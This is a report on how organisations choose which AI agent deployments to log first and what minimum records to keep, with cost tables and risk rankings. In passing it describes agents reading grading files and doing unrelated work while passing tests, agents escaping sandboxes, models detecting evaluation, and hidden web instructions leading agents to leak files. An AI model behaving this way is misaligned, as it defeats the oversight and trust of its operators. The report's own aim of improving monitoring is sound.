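# Risk-prioritised logging of AI agents: which deployments to instrument first and what the minimum log must contain

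## What an agent's behavioural log is

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions over several steps. It acts through tools, which are functions outside the model for tasks such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. A behavioural log is a time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, decisions and actions, and the effects of those actions.

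Organisations use agents to answer customers, write code and handle office paperwork, and many run more agents than their staff can watch. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Recording everything costs money, so an organisation has to decide which agents get a full log first and what the rest must record in the meantime. Both decisions require knowing what an agent does between receiving a request and finishing it, because those steps produce the records.

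### One refund request, step by step

An invented online shop has a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer wants a refund for a kettle, order 4471, which cost £38 and arrived 41 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but an old help page that is still online gives the limit as 60.

The model cannot access any of this on its own. The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles an input from the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the customer's message, and the result of a search of the help pages, which here is the old page. The harness sends this input to the model, and the model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a tool, in this case the order look-up on order 4471. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness runs it, and the order system returns the price and the delivery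 date.

The harness adds this result to the input and calls the model again. The input now includes a delivery date 41 days ago and a page stating a 60-day refund window, so the model requests a call to the refund tool, giving the order number and the amount. The payment service pays out £38. A third call to the model produces a polite message to the customer.

That makes three model calls, two tool calls and one refund the shop did not owe. Each step could leave a short or full record.

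| Step | Short record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Input assembled | Version of the instructions; names of the help pages retrieved | Complete text of everything the model received |
| Model called | Model name and version; time; length of input and output | The model's complete response, with its reasoning where the provider exposes it |
| Tool called | Tool name; order number and amount; account and permission behind the call | The same, plus the tool's definition as it stood that day |
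| Result returned | Success or failure; payment confirmation number | The complete order record and payment response |
| Next step chosen | A link from each call to the result before it; the approver, if there was one | The same, plus the complete updated input |

These records form a trace when they are linked from the customer's first message to the final reply. An investigator who wants to know why the shop paid needs the first row. The name of the help page is enough if the shop kept a copy of the page as it stood that day. Without that copy, the investigator needs the full text if someone has since edited or deleted the page. In a post on its security blog, Microsoft recommends capturing which components went into each input, where each came from and how far the system trusted it.

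The model's reasoning is less reliably available to log. Some providers return it encrypted, as Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues point out in *AgentSpy* (2026), so the log may contain the agent's actions without readable reasoning.

### Producing records, examining them, and testing before release

Instrumentation means making an agent produce records. In the shop, an engineer adds code to the harness that logs every tool call. OpenTelemetry is an open project that maintains common instrumentation software. Its guide, *Instrumentation*, describes how engineers can either change the application's own code or attach ready-made software that records what happens at the application's edges. For the refund agent, the ready-made software would probably record calls to the model provider and the payment service, but it would be less likely to record which help page the harness gave the model.

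Logging means writing and keeping those records. Monitoring means having a person or a program examine them, live or afterwards, to detect failures. An organisation can log without monitoring. The European Union's AI Act also separates the two. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act's articles on record-keeping and human oversight impose different duties.

Other writers use "logging" and "monitoring" more loosely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, counts any measurement of a system in operation as monitoring, including data collection. IMDA lists "logging and monitoring" as a single component of an agent. Combining the two is fine for a diagram, but makes it easy to overlook logs that nobody reads.

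Evaluation before release also differs from logging. Suppose the shop tests its agent on several hundred made-up requests, in a test copy that includes only the current help page. The agent could pass every test and still pay out wrongly in its first week. Rao and colleagues note more generally that evaluators mostly work in controlled environments, that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Inspecting an agent's configuration can show what it could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did (Zhao 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

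### Why ordinary infrastructure logs fall short

The shop already has logs. Its web server recorded an incoming message, its database recorded a query, and its payment service recorded a valid request from an authorised account. Every entry is accurate and has the status "success", but none contains the help page.

Ben Naim (2026), in *What to Log for AI Agent Activity*, describes three logs that a company running agents on cloud servers usually has. The audit log of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, covers requests to the system's control interface but not the tools an agent calls inside its own program. The container log holds only what the program prints. The cloud provider's audit log can show that the agent's account called a model at 14:32:07, but not the prompt or the earlier tool result that led to the call. Ben Naim works for ARMO, which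 sells a way to produce the missing records, so his proposed solution warrants more caution than his description of the gaps.

Microsoft describes a worse case than a wrong refund. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web, and the research agent fetches a page containing hidden instructions. The email agent receives that text as trusted input and forwards confidential documents to an attacker. This triggers no errors or alerts, and the usual health metrics stay normal. Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is up, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Infrastructure logs mostly serve operational monitoring.

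Records from the harness close much of this gap, but they are incomplete wherever a tool can start other programs. Bühler and colleagues explain that when an agent runs a helper script, its own log records the command but not the files the script reads or the hosts it contacts. They therefore recorded activity at the level of the operating system, for the agent and every program it started, on 77 benchmark tasks with three models and three runs per task. In 18% of the tasks where all three runs passed their tests, the agent had also done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used for grading. A log of outcomes would not have shown this behaviour. These agents could run arbitrary commands, so the percentages matter a good deal for a coding agent but little for a refund agent with two narrow tools.

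Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentSight* that operating-system records alone cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Their tool intercepts the traffic between the agent and its model and matches it to system events. In one demonstration, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model that read the merged trace flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

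Logs also lose information when work passes between agents. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that company audit logs and ordinary traces capture each local action well, but that nobody can reliably tell from them whose authority a chain of agents acted on. If the shop's support agent handed refunds to a separate payments agent, the payment entry might name only the payments agent.

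### What people use the log for

Stopping a run has the tightest deadline, because a program has to read the record before the refund goes out. The record can be very short, with just the tool name, amount and account for the program to check against a limit. Someone also has to connect the record to a control that can halt the refund. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes most logging and tracing tools as retrospective, since they collect data for later inspection and do not influence the agent while it runs.

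To help find the cause of a failure, a log must record content and the links between steps. IMDA describes tests that Google and Singaporean government agencies ran on agents that operate a computer's screen and browser. One agent helped citizens apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it put irrelevant personal details into the application. The testers had logged its reasoning at each step, and found that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes presumed it had to include everything it had received. A list of form fields would have exposed the error but not these two explanations, which call for different corrections to the agent's instructions.

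An auditor cares more about who wrote a record than about how long it is. Zhao constructs a teaching case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log refers to a permission. The firm's authorisation server holds a matching approval for that recipient and attachment, dated before the email was sent, and the mail gateway (the shared service that handles all outgoing mail) recorded the delivery. For a second email, the agent's log has only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the authorisation server holds no approval. The firm's policy required an approval on that server, so the second email contradicts the firm's claim. The agent's log alone could not have shown whether either email was properly approved. Digitally signing the log would not change that, because a signature protects existing entries but cannot reveal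 that the agent left one out.

Of the uses of a log, learning how often an agent fails is the easiest for organisations to spoil without noticing. It requires records of the successful runs as well as the failed ones, or a sample drawn in a known way. The content of any single run matters less. If the shop kept records only of conversations that end in a complaint, its measured rate of wrong refunds would be close to zero, because customers who get refunds they were not owed do not complain.

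Ben Naim similarly compares the log's readers and concludes that a log must satisfy all of them at once. IMDA advises organisations to set their objectives first and then decide what to log, giving priority to high-risk activities such as database updates and financial transactions. Ben Naim's advice is practical for a company with one agent, but IMDA's is a more realistic place to start for a company with two hundred.

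### Depth and coverage

Depth is how much an organisation records about one agent. Coverage is the share of its agents, or of their sessions, that it records to a stated depth. People often confuse the two. One company with 40 agents might keep every prompt and tool result for four of them, while another with 40 agents keeps only the tool name and time of each call for all of them. Both could truthfully say that they log their agents. But the first could explain a wrong refund only if one of those four agents made it, and the second could list every refund without being able to explain any of them.

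Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, treat how detailed the logs are and where to monitor heavily as two separate choices for a company.

Default settings can leave a company with wide and shallow records that nobody chose. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which are still in development, specify which fields a record of one model call should have. They require the type of operation and the provider's name, and they recommend token counts (tokens are the word fragments in which models measure text). The messages sent to the model, its responses, the system instructions and the list of tools are all opt-in. This is reasonable, since the messages are likely to contain personal data. But a company that installed software that follows them on every agent, with the default settings, would have full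 coverage and no prompts. In the refund case, it could tell roughly how long the input was but not what it contained.

### Why the deployment is the unit to rank

A ranking has to compare deployments. A deployment is one agent configuration in one use, with its own tools, permissions, data and owner. If the shop used the same model for a second agent that summarises staff meetings, a ranking of models would put both agents in the same place, though only one can pay out money.

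Almost all the risk factors in IMDA's framework apply at this level. They include access to sensitive data, the ability to change records as well as read them, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, exposure to outside systems, and how freely the agent chooses its own steps. Srikumar, Chmielinski and colleagues, writing for the Partnership on AI, similarly distinguish agents that select and chain tools freely from those confined to predefined tools. Developers can build both kinds on the same model.

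A new model version may interpret the old help page differently, or give more weight to instructions hidden in a web page. IMDA lists model updates among the events that should trigger a review. This is a reason to rank a deployment again when its model changes, so the deployment's description should include the model.

A deployment may be too large a unit to score, because a single score can hide differences in risk among the tasks one agent handles. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, assessed an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves password resets without an engineer. For changes to the company's chart of accounts, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch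 security settings.

The definition covers this case because permissions are part of a deployment. An organisation that runs the same software under two sets of permissions has two deployments to rank. Similarly, if the shop raises the refund agent's limit from £50 to £5,000, it has a different deployment, even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

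## Why organisations log some agents before others

The argument for letting risk decide which agents an organisation logs first has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Making agents produce records, and having people examine those records, costs money and staff time.
2. The harm to expect from an agent's failures differs greatly between deployments.
3. Organisations can estimate these differences before anything goes wrong.
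4. Where the expected harm is small, an organisation can tolerate thinner records for a while.
5. So effort should go first to the deployments that carry the most risk.

Most of the reasons for logging some agents before others are sound. Storage is a poor one at the scale of most organisations, although it is often the first cost people mention.

### The case made in July 2026

Srikumar and Nguyen illustrate the argument with a bank whose agents take on new clients. The agents verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, they argue, keeping and processing the records would become impractically expensive. Detecting failures live adds computing costs, and someone must review whatever the detector flags. At the bank, the reviewer must decide whether the agent's judgement about a client was defensible or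 discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice at sorting alerts. Security teams already do similar work, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout.

They therefore propose that companies tier their monitoring by the risk of each deployment, so that an agent checking loan applications for compliance is monitored more closely than an agent summarising meeting notes. Their precedent is network security, where teams stopped trying to record everything. Instead, a team might log one packet of traffic in every 1,000 and concentrate on the parts of the network where an intrusion would do the most damage.

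Srikumar and Nguyen also claim that companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They give no source for the claim, and it would be hard to check without a survey. Ordinary advice on cutting log bills shows how this could happen. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs*, a guide to Amazon's cloud logging service, tells readers to rank their logs by daily volume and start with the largest. An agent that handles long, complicated cases would be near the top of that list whatever its risk. But the guide also recommends keeping high-value logs in the full-featured store, so cost is not its only criterion.

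### What 100,000 sessions cost to keep

If the bank's agents handle 100,000 sessions a month, the logs would take up 100 GB a month at 1 MB per session, or 1 TB at 10 MB per session.

Both sizes are realistic for long sessions, and the difference is mostly repetition. The model's input grows with each step, so a log that stores the complete input every time also stores the early messages every time. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents' input grew at 99.6% of steps in sessions with Claude and 96.6% in sessions with Codex. An average session had more than nine user requests, each taking the agent around eight steps, for a total of about 72 steps.

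*TraceDance* (2026) reports that real sessions ended with an average context of 62,309 tokens for the coding agent Claude Code and 43,020 for another agent, OpenClaw. At roughly four bytes per token, the Claude Code context takes up about 250 KB, so one copy and its metadata fit easily within 1 MB. If the input grew steadily to 62,309 tokens over 72 steps and the harness logged all of it at each step, the log would hold about 2.2 million tokens, or 9 MB. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from two different collections of sessions. The kettle refund conversation, with three model calls, would need far less than 1 MB.

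The repetition is also avoidable. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) proposes a database for agent records and treats repeated context and branching into subagents as defining features of those records. Storing each message once and referring back to it would bring the 10 MB session much closer to 1 MB.

Prices for receiving this data vary by a factor of five. In the examples in *Amazon CloudWatch*, AWS charges $0.50 per GB, plus $0.12 per GB to find and mask sensitive data. Dynatrace charges $0.20 per GiB, a slightly larger unit, and Datadog's *Pricing* starts at $0.10 per GB. At AWS, storing the data for a year costs less than receiving it. Storage there costs $0.03 per GB per month, or $0.36 per GB per year, based on the compressed size.

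Tools for tracing agents often charge by the number of calls or runs. The paid plan for Datadog's *LLM Observability* starts at $160 a month and includes 100,000 model calls, which would cover about 33,000 refund conversations but only about 1,400 coding sessions of 72 steps. LangChain's tracing service, LangSmith, charges half a cent per trace plus a quarter of a cent for longer retention, according to its competitor Langfuse. If each session is one trace, 100,000 sessions cost at most $750.

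So Srikumar and Nguyen's claim about the cost of retention is hard to support for a bank of this size, though it becomes true for much larger operations. At 100 million sessions of 10 MB each, AWS's $0.50 per GB comes to $500,000 a month. Vendors are also making it cheaper to keep everything. In July 2026 AWS began moving logs to cheaper storage automatically. *Amazon CloudWatch Logs announces intelligent tiering for storage* (AWS, 2026) presents this as an alternative to filtering out high-volume logs.

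### What they cost to read

Manually reviewing each of the 100,000 sessions for two minutes would take about 3,333 hours a month, the full-time work of about 21 people at 160 hours each.

Two minutes is also optimistic. A session of 62,309 tokens is about 47,000 words of English, which would take about three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most of that reading would be wasted. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. A reviewer with two minutes would have to work from a summary or look only at the final action.

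Programs can read the sessions instead. *You can't debug what you can't see* (CNCF, 2026) describes a team that automatically checks completed traces for loops, high costs and tool errors. People review only the flagged sessions. This is cheap, but it would have missed the wrong refund for the kettle, which involved no loops or tool errors and only two tool calls. A second model could compare each refund with the current policy. LangChain's *Pricing* lists a ready-made evaluator that looks for apparent errors at $0.015 per run, or $1,500 to check all of the month's sessions.

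The table puts these figures side by side. It leaves out free allowances, and the reviewer's wage of $40 an hour is invented.

| Monthly cost for 100,000 sessions | At 1 MB each | At 10 MB each |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the logs, Datadog | $10 | $100 |
| Receiving the logs, AWS | $50 | $500 |
| Masking sensitive data, AWS | $12 | $120 |
| Keeping the month's logs for a year, before compression, AWS | $36 | $360 |
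| One automated evaluation per session, LangChain | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Two minutes of human review per session | about $133,000 | about $133,000 |

At this scale, reading all the logs costs more than 200 times as much as receiving them, even with the larger logs and the higher price. A team with 100 hours for review each month could review only 3,000 of the 100,000 sessions, so it has to choose which ones.

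### What it takes to produce the records

Vendors publish their price per gigabyte, but nobody publishes how much work it takes to make a given agent produce useful records, because that depends on who wrote the harness and what the agent interacts with. If a hypothetical company had 200 agents and each needed five days of engineering, two engineers would need more than two years to finish the 1,000 days of work. Even if the company intended to instrument every agent, it would have to decide which ones come first.

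Rao and colleagues collected the obstacles that practitioners report. They ran three workshops in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted statements from the workshop notes and the papers by theme. Several participants mentioned the cost of comprehensive monitoring, and some singled out long agent tasks. Others described difficulty hiring qualified experts or training existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with blind spots and overconfidence. The study identifies problems but does not measure how large they are or how many organisations have them. Its literature review stopped at June 2025, so it predates much of the present use of agents.

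Fragmented logging is the obstacle that money does least to remove. When parts of a system run in different places, someone has to gather their logs and match them up. Rao and colleagues cite work pointing out that communication delays in a large distributed system make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Other obstacles are contractual. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank, the records of one client's case are spread across organisations that do not share them. The bank can instrument its own harness, but it needs an outside supplier's agreement to see what happened inside that supplier's system. Rao and colleagues also report that a company's privacy commitments to its business customers can prevent it from passing logs on.

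Limited engineering time and human attention therefore force organisations to choose which agents to log first. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, says on the page for its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that monitoring systems can add costs comparable to those of deploying the agents, which is already expensive. It gives no breakdown there. If live monitoring does cost that much, most of the money must go on detection and review, since storage is far too cheap to account for it.

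### How far expected harm differs, and who can tell in advance

The expected loss from a deployment is the number of sessions, times the chance of a failure in each, times the average loss per failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a month the shop's refund agent handles 10,000 conversations and wrongly pays out an average of £38 in one of every 100. Its expected loss is £3,800. An agent that summarises 200 staff meetings in the same month might make a mistake in one of every 20, each costing £5 of someone's time to correct, so its expected loss is £50. The refund agent's expected loss is 76 times larger. Instrumenting it might take two or three times as long, but is very unlikely to take 76 times as long, so it should come first.

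The comparison is harder to make once it includes rare, severe failures. Suppose the refund agent also has a one-in-a-million chance per conversation of leaking the customer database, at a cost of £2 million. This adds £20,000 a month to the expected loss, more than five times the cost of all the wrong refunds. But the shop would wait more than eight years, on average, to see one leak, so it has to guess the probability because it cannot learn it from experience.

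Before launch, an organisation can check an agent's permissions, such as database access, as well as its spending limits and connections to outside systems. These limit how much damage a failure could do. The resulting estimate of risk is rough, but it is usually enough to separate a refund agent from a meeting agent.

The estimate has to start from what an agent can reach, because its stated purpose can mislead. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker email it instructions to pass on the user's sensitive files. Ranking deployments by purpose would probably have put an office assistant low on the list. The research agent in Microsoft's example is even harder to rank. It could do little harm except through the email agent it reported to, so an organisation that scores each deployment alone would miss the risk.

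Estimates also go out of date. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent that could only read when someone ranked it may now be able to write.

A mistakenly low risk ranking can also be hard to correct. If an agent keeps thin records that nobody reads, few people will notice its failures, and the lack of reported failures will seem to confirm that it was safe. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described a version of this problem as the streetlight effect, where people search where data already exists. They also described employees who use AI services through personal accounts, which the employer cannot rank because it does not know about them. The workshops' list of open questions included whether monitoring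 should follow risk at all. A reasonable precaution is to read a few randomly chosen sessions from low-ranked agents, which takes little effort and can show that the ranking is wrong.

### When thinner records are tolerable

An organisation cannot log a run after it has happened, so if it keeps thin records for an agent, it accepts that it may never be able to explain some of that agent's failures.

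How much this matters depends partly on how soon someone notices a mistake. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people cannot necessarily undo an agent's actions, and that it might take them hours or days to notice a mistake. The default settings of commercial tracing tools can cover a delay of days, since LangChain keeps basic traces for 14 days and Datadog keeps traces for 15. But if the shop finds its wrong refunds in the quarterly accounts, the detailed traces will be gone. If an agent's errors take a long time to surface, a short record kept for a year may be more useful than a complete one kept for two weeks, and the shop could easily afford the year-long record at the prices above.

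Whether a harm is small also depends on whose losses are counted. A hypothetical recruitment agent that wrongly rejects a good applicant costs the employer almost nothing, since it has other applicants, but the rejected applicant may lose a year's income. An employer that counted only its own losses would rank this agent near the bottom of its list. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that companies have few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to the people their systems affect. Rao and colleagues also cite work on harms spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual case reveals them. The premise is defensible only if the estimate of harm includes losses to customers, applicants and other outsiders. It also assumes that the period of thin logging will end, so someone should set a review date.

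### Whether effort should follow risk exactly

Even if the premises are true, logging the riskiest agent first can be a mistake, because the priority should depend on how much loss the work prevents. Two more invented deployments show the difference. The first has an expected loss of £10,000 a month, but a person already approves each of its actions, so better logs and review would prevent only 10% of the loss, or £1,000 a month. Its harness is old, and instrumenting it would take 40 days. The second has an expected loss of £4,000 a month. Logging and review would prevent half of that, or £2,000 a month, and the work would take 10 days.

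The first job saves £1,000 a month for 40 days' work, or £25 a month for each day of work. The second saves £2,000 a month for 10 days' work, or £200 a month for each day. The second job should therefore go first, even though its agent is less risky.

Few organisations can say what share of the losses from an agent a log would prevent, so a formula that needs this number will often rest on a guess. Risk is the part they can estimate best, so it makes sense to rank deployments by risk, then move one up if it is obviously quick to instrument or down if strong controls already catch its failures. An organisation may also need a log to answer a complaint or satisfy an auditor, even if the log prevents no loss.

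### Should every agent have basic records before launch?

An organisation could instead require every agent to produce a basic record before launch, and use risk only to decide how much more to keep and who reads it. If 100 GB costs $50 to take in, leaving an agent out saves very little. The engineer building the harness can add the records most easily, since adding them later means relearning how the agent works. Most importantly, having a basic record for every agent limits the damage when the risk ranking is wrong. If the meeting agent turns out to have leaked something, someone can at least find out when, and through which tool.

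This rule does not deal with agents already running. The company with 200 uninstrumented agents still has 1,000 days of work to do, and switching them all off until then could do more harm than the failures it fears. An agent bought from a supplier may not expose the records the rule requires. A strict rule could also push employees towards personal accounts that their employer cannot see.

These objections concern the backlog and the exceptions. Basic records should still be a condition of launch for new agents that the organisation builds itself. The organisation can then use risk to decide which older agents engineers work on first, and which agents get deeper records and more human attention. Srikumar and Nguyen take a similar position, calling for an industry-wide format that covers which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed.

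### Could restrictions replace watching?

A more radical objection is that organisations should spend the money on limiting what agents can do instead of watching them. A limit works before the damage happens, whether or not anyone is paying attention. If the payment service rejects any refund above £50, the shop cannot lose £5,000 in a single refund. With 3,333 hours of review, the shop might still discover such a refund only after the money has gone.

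miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, extends this from blocking actions to making them reversible. Much safety work on agents assumes that a monitor must catch a bad action as it happens. If the system can hold or undo actions instead, an imperfect monitor matters less, because an action has no lasting effect until someone has reviewed it. The shop could hold each refund for a day before releasing it, for example. miclchen presents this as a complement to detection.

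Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter, but reply that relying on them alone means assuming an organisation can predict how its agents will fail, whereas monitoring is meant to catch the failures it did not predict. In the kettle refund, for example, the agent used the right tool, for a real order, within a £50 limit. No restriction on its permissions would have stopped the payment unless someone had already thought of the outdated help page, and in that case they would have deleted the page.

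Reversal also has limits. The Partnership on AI lists sending messages, deleting data and starting financial transactions among the actions an agent cannot take back. Holding these actions for review would again require a reviewer and the 3,333 hours. Undoing a mistake also requires a record showing that it happened and exactly what the agent changed.

Even so, restrictions should often come first, because they can be quick to apply and they change the ranking. If the shop removes the refund agent's access to the full customer database, the £20,000 a month of expected loss from a leak disappears, and the agent may no longer need to be logged first. The shop then needs a different record, showing that the restriction is still in place and that the agent has not found another route to the same data.

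## How to rank deployments by risk

An organisation can only rank the agents it knows about, so it starts with an inventory of its deployments that records each one's owner, tools, permissions and data access.

### Building the inventory

Banks have long kept inventories of the statistical models they use for jobs such as credit scoring. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) argues that these inventories, which people update by hand from time to time, go out of date too quickly for agents. Someone can change an agent's purpose by editing its instructions, and the provider can update the underlying model without the bank doing anything.

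One proposal is for a program to fill in the inventory by scanning the agents' configuration files. For each agent, it records the model and its version, the tools, a digital fingerprint of the instructions, and the other systems the agent depends on. The scan runs on a schedule and whenever someone changes a configuration file. If an agent depends on a system that is missing from the inventory, a person must investigate before the agent can be approved.

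This kind of scan finds only agents whose configuration files the organisation holds. It would miss a CV-screening agent that runs on a supplier's servers, or an assistant that an employee uses through a personal account. Invoices from model providers, software contracts, expense claims and gateway traffic can reveal some of these. IMDA recommends that organisations issue every agent's identity from one central system and tie it to a responsible person or department. A company database can then refuse access to any agent without one. But an agent that uses an employee's login will still gain access, and the database will record the employee's name.

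A ranking also needs to record who or what acts on each agent's output and when someone last ranked the agent. An ordinary list of software would probably lack both entries. If nobody can say what permissions an agent has, the organisation should rank it as though they were broad. Otherwise, an owner could get a low ranking by leaving the entry blank.

### Which facts about an agent matter

The Partnership on AI uses three factors to judge how much an agent needs live failure detection. Stakes are how serious a failure could be, and reversibility is how easily someone could undo it. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing and combining tools or keeping a memory between sessions. IMDA uses ten factors. Five affect how much harm a failure would do, and five affect how likely a failure is.

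| Question about the deployment | Partnership on AI | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would a failure be? | Stakes | Tolerance for error in the domain; access to sensitive data |
| Could anyone undo it? | Reversibility | Reversibility |
| How much can the agent do? | Affordances | Scope of actions; access to external systems |
| How freely does it choose its steps? | Affordances | Autonomy |
| What else makes failure likely? | No separate factor | Complex tasks; complex systems; exposure to external systems; an outside supplier |

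The two lists mostly agree. Both treat financial transactions as risky and summarising as fairly safe. But the Partnership on AI also counts access to sensitive personal data as high stakes. An agent that summarises disciplinary hearings has such access, so its rating should depend on the data it can read rather than on what its task is called.

IMDA counts external systems as a factor in both harm and likelihood. They affect the harm because an agent that sends data out can leak it, and the likelihood because an agent that reads web pages can pick up hidden instructions. IMDA also treats an outside supplier as a source of risk, because the organisation may have less visibility and control.

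The Partnership on AI lists anything an agent does in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, as reversible. Those actions are reversible only while the agent stays inside the sandbox, and agents got out of test environments in 2026.

Neither list includes how often the agent runs, although this also affects its expected loss.

### Tiers at Dayos and MSD

Some companies sort agents or tasks into risk tiers. Everything in a tier receives the same depth of logging and review, though companies often use tiers for other decisions too.

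Dayos put 60% of its IT tickets in the lowest tier, where the agent works without an engineer. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly. Another 30% of tickets need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%.

Dayos gets no record of agent actions on its riskiest tickets because the agent takes none. The safest tickets come with a record of the agent's reasoning for every action, which makes sense because no engineer is watching at the time. A company that matched the amount of logging to the severity of the ticket would log least where the agent acts unwatched.

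The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. It considers what each agent can do, how closely people oversee it, and what data it can see. Lower-level agents get a quick approval, middle-level agents get an impact assessment, and higher-level agents get an architecture review, with testing where appropriate. Before it enables the higher levels, MSD is adding software at its AI gateway to enforce its policies while agents run.

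Dayos mainly uses its tiers to set how much the agent may do alone, and MSD uses its levels to set how an agent gets approved. Both schemes can help decide what to log, but neither company designed its scheme only for that. IMDA reports how much Dayos saved on software licences but gives no error rates by tier, so the case is evidence that sorting tasks this way is workable, but it doesn't show whether the sorting is accurate.

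*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also uses five levels, but defines them by the user's role, from operator to observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capabilities. An organisation could therefore reduce an agent's risk by making its user an approver instead of an observer, before spending anything on logs.

### Expected loss and the value of a log

Tiers do not rank the agents within them. An organisation can compare agents in the same tier by expected yearly loss, p × L, where p is the chance of a serious failure in a year and L is the loss if it happens. It can also compare them by the expected loss that logging would avoid per unit of cost, p × L × r / c, where r is the share of the loss avoided and c is the yearly cost of logging. The cost c should include review, because a log that nobody reads avoids very little loss.

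The table applies both measures to a company with six agents. All the figures are invented.

| Deployment | p | L | p × L | r | c | p × L × r / c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 0.20 | $500,000 | $100,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | 2.5 |
| Coding agent | 0.10 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | 0.4 | $80,000 | 1.0 |
| Meeting summariser | 0.30 | $10,000 | $3,000 | 0.2 | $10,000 | 0.06 |
| Read-only support agent | 0.20 | $50,000 | $10,000 | 0.3 | $15,000 | 0.2 |
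| Vendor-hosted CV screener | 0.10 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 0.3 | $60,000 | 0.5 |
| Sandboxed test agent | 0.02 | $3,000,000 | $60,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | 3.0 |

The coding agent ranks first by expected loss, the refund agent and the CV screener tie for second, and the test agent is fourth. The ratio in the last column puts the test agent first, because each dollar spent on logging it avoids $3 of expected loss. The refund agent is next, then the coding agent.

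A ratio below 1 means full logging costs more than the losses it avoids. Logging all six agents in full would cost $195,000 a year and avoid $193,600 in losses, so the company would roughly break even. Logging only the test, refund and coding agents would cost $110,000 and avoid $160,000.

Working down the ratios can miss the best combination when one job would use up most of the budget. Suppose a company with $100,000 follows the ratios. It logs the test agent and the refund agent, can't afford the coding agent, and spends the rest on the CV screener and the meeting summariser. This avoids $110,600. Logging just the coding agent and the refund agent also costs $100,000, but avoids $130,000. With six agents, the company can check the combinations by hand.

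### How far to trust the numbers

Parts of the ranking would stay the same even if the estimates were badly wrong. The coding agent's ratio would only equal the refund agent's 2.5 even if logging avoided all of the coding agent's losses instead of 40%. The meeting summariser's ratio would rise to 0.3 at most. The CV screener's position is less certain, because doubling its r would raise its ratio to 1.0, the same as the coding agent's.

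The screener's $1 million includes rejected applicants' losses as well as the employer's. If the employer counted only its own losses and put them at $50,000, the ratio would be 0.025 and the screener would come last. The law may require records of a recruitment agent whatever its ratio.

Splitting p into two parts makes it easier to estimate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure gets past the controls and causes harm. The refund agent's 0.20 might combine a 0.8 chance of a serious error during the year with a 0.25 chance that the payment checks miss it. Testing the agent helps estimate the 0.8, and deliberately sending bad refunds through the payment checks helps estimate the 0.25.

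Srivastava's formula covers only losses that begin with a failure. An agent can also do harm while working as its owner intended, or because someone misuses it, and those losses need a separate estimate. Srivastava also declines to convert harms such as loss of dignity into money and add them to financial losses. An organisation that takes the same view cannot rely on the ratio alone to rank an agent like the CV screener.

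The test agent's p, the chance that it gets out of its sandbox and does serious damage, is the hardest to estimate because the company has never seen this happen. If p is 0.0005 instead of 0.02, the expected loss drops from $60,000 to $1,500 and the ratio from 3.0 to 0.075. The agent then falls from first place to fifth, just ahead of the meeting summariser.

A year without an escape would hardly help the company choose between these estimates, because such a year is 98% likely if p is 0.02 and 99.95% likely if p is 0.0005. The company would learn more by having someone try to break out of the sandbox.

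A company can decide whether to log the agent with a less precise risk estimate than it needs to rank it. The log costs $10,000 a year and avoids $30,000 in losses if the higher estimate is right, or $750 if the lower one is. It is therefore worth paying for if the company thinks the higher estimate has at least about a one-in-three chance of being right.

### The trouble with multiplying scores

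Many organisations score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 instead of using dollar estimates. They multiply the two scores or look up the pair in a grid called a risk matrix.

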